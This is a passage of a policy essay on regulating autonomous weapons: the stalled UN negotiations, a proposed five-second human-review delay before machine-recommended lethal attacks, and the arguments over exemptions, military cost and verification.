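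About 100 countries wanted binding rules soon. *'Killer robots'* (The News International, 2026) reported that the United States, Russia and Israel opposed this. The convention has 128 members and decides by consensus, so one determined opponent can block a treaty. ABC News quoted the UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, who called the outcome a "significant achievement" but said it could be seen as a glass half full or half empty.

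The pessimistic view seems more accurate. The group had already spent three years writing elements of an agreement, and Austria had warned in September that another mandate only to discuss them would not resolve the remaining issues. The new mandate has a deadline and a text to start from, but it does not oblige the opponents to accept limits in 2028 that they rejected in 2026.

Supporters could negotiate outside the convention, as states did for the 1997 landmine ban. But a treaty on autonomous weapons without the United States, Russia and Israel would not bind some of the countries most likely to build and use them. Russia has said that moving the subject to another forum would be counterproductive.

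### A five-second delay

Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group in Washington, proposes in *Minutes to Seconds to Machines Running the Whole Show* that Congress require at least five seconds between a machine's recommendation to use lethal force and the attack. The rule would cover attacks on people and on "platforms", such as vehicles and ships. It would not apply to systems that intercept projectiles, such as C-RAM or the devices that protect tanks from rockets, and commanders could waive it when operations required.

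ARI bases the five-second figure mainly on studies of drivers who take back control from an automated car. Drivers with less than about three seconds could not form even a minimal picture of their surroundings. Understanding improved with more time up to about seven seconds, but little after that. Five seconds falls between these two points. ARI also cites combat research in which delays of about ten seconds in updating positions made it harder to tell friend from foe.

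The military cost of five seconds depends on how far the target can move.

| Target | Speed | Distance covered in five seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Fast anti-ship missile | 850 m/s | 4,250 metres |
| Slower anti-ship missile | 300 m/s | 1,500 metres |
| Propeller drone | 50 m/s | 250 metres |
| Lorry | 60 km/h | 83 metres |
| Running soldier | 15 km/h | 21 metres |
| Building | 0 | 0 |

The slower missile would cross nearly the whole range of a Phalanx gun during the delay, so the exemption for interception is necessary. The delay would rarely matter if the target were a lorry or a soldier, and extending it to five minutes would make little difference if the target were a building.

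Five seconds is much less likely to be enough for real judgement. A driver looks directly at the road and performs a familiar task, while an officer has to work out what a symbol represents, whether it is a lawful target and who is nearby. In the experiments on automation bias, participants had seven or ten seconds to assess a single aircraft and still sometimes followed wrong advice. Five seconds may be enough to notice an obvious error, such as a friendly symbol in the wrong place, but it is rarely enough to find new evidence.

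The shootdown of the British Tornado is a poor example for the proposal. ARI puts the time between detection and impact at under ten seconds, but according to the official British account, the Patriot crew had about a minute to decide. If a minute was not enough, five seconds would not have been either. ARI itself accepts that the case does not prove a five-second rule would have prevented the deaths.

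Another problem with the exemption is that the machine's own classification may determine whether it applies. Both Patriot shootdowns in 2003 followed false reports of a missile, so a rule exempting incoming projectiles would have exempted both launches. A safer exemption would depend on something the software cannot get wrong, such as the weapon's range being too short to reach passing aircraft.

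A high volume of recommendations can also defeat the rule. If ten appear together and their delays run at once, the operator has half a second for each. Even if the delays ran one after another, a single officer could approve 1,000 targets in 83 minutes. The rule would not have slowed anyone down at the pace of the first day in Iran, and a five-second delay would not have made the old record of the school in Minab any less convincing.

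The proposal is still useful as a minimum. It would rule out immediate automatic attacks on people and vehicles unless a commander had waived the rule, and give an attentive operator a chance to press the stop button. ARI would also allow but not require commanders to set longer delays where errors are hard to reverse, many civilians are present, or the type of target is ambiguous. Those conditions correspond closely to the three criteria, and the longer delays would do more to protect people than the five-second delay.

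### The case against new limits

Russia mainly argued in Geneva that new rules are unnecessary. According to the United Nations transcript, its delegate said that the law of war already applies fully to weapons that use AI, that human control ensures compliance, and that each state should decide what form that control takes. The argument has some merit. Sending an explosive drone to a gas station in a city may break existing law whether or not the drone chooses the exact object to hit, and a government that ignores existing law will probably ignore new rules too.

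Austria replied that leaving the details to each state would produce many conflicting interpretations and undermine the law. Existing law requires a commander to avoid excessive harm, but it doesn't specify how long a weapon may search without supervision. A specific time limit is easier to teach, program and check before launch than a general duty. Such a limit would help most in armies that want to obey the law but have little time to work out what it requires.

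Some opponents argue that limits would lead to more deaths or give the enemy an advantage. ARI concedes that if China or Russia fields weapons that attack at machine speed, a five-second delay will put American forces at a disadvantage. Limits on targets can also endanger soldiers. Suppose that 60 of the 100 lorries on a road carry enemy troops and 40 carry refugees. A rule that restricts autonomous weapons to objects that are military by nature would spare all 100, and the troops who get through may kill soldiers on the other side. Without the rule, a drone that recognised lorries perfectly would still hit refugees in 40 per cent of its attacks. The limit is reasonable if someone can approve attacks on the lorries another way, but a commander whose communications are jammed may be unable to.

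Russia went further and claimed that autonomous weapons can reduce harm to civilians. This is plausible for weapons that defend against missiles at sea, which the rules mostly do not restrict. But there is too little evidence to justify removing limits on drones that hunt for targets in towns.

Limits can also protect the side that accepts them. ARI gives the example of software trained on aerial images of Houston, which would not perform well over Russia or Germany because the landscape looks different. Such software may give wrong answers with high confidence, which could waste munitions or hit friendly troops. Restricting a weapon to the kind of place where it has been tested prevents some of these failures. If each weapon could attack only a few times, an enemy who discovered how to deceive the software would gain less.

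The hardest objection to answer is that nobody could verify the limits. Inspectors would need to examine source code and training data, but Turkey insisted that nothing in the Geneva report should oblige states to share either. Even with the code, inspectors could not know what software an army would install the next day.

Some limits are easier to check because they depend on hardware. Inspectors can measure a drone's fuel tank to estimate its range, count its warheads to estimate how often it can attack, and look for an antenna to judge whether anyone could recall it. Wreckage can reveal more, as it did in Zaporizhzhia. The Geneva draft would also require states to investigate possible violations themselves, but the slow American inquiry into Minab is a reason not to expect much from these investigations.

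Countries follow some rules that no outsider can check. The Pentagon adopted its directive without foreign inspection, presumably in part because a weapon that attacks the wrong target endangers American troops too. That motive is weaker when the only people at risk are civilians on the other side.
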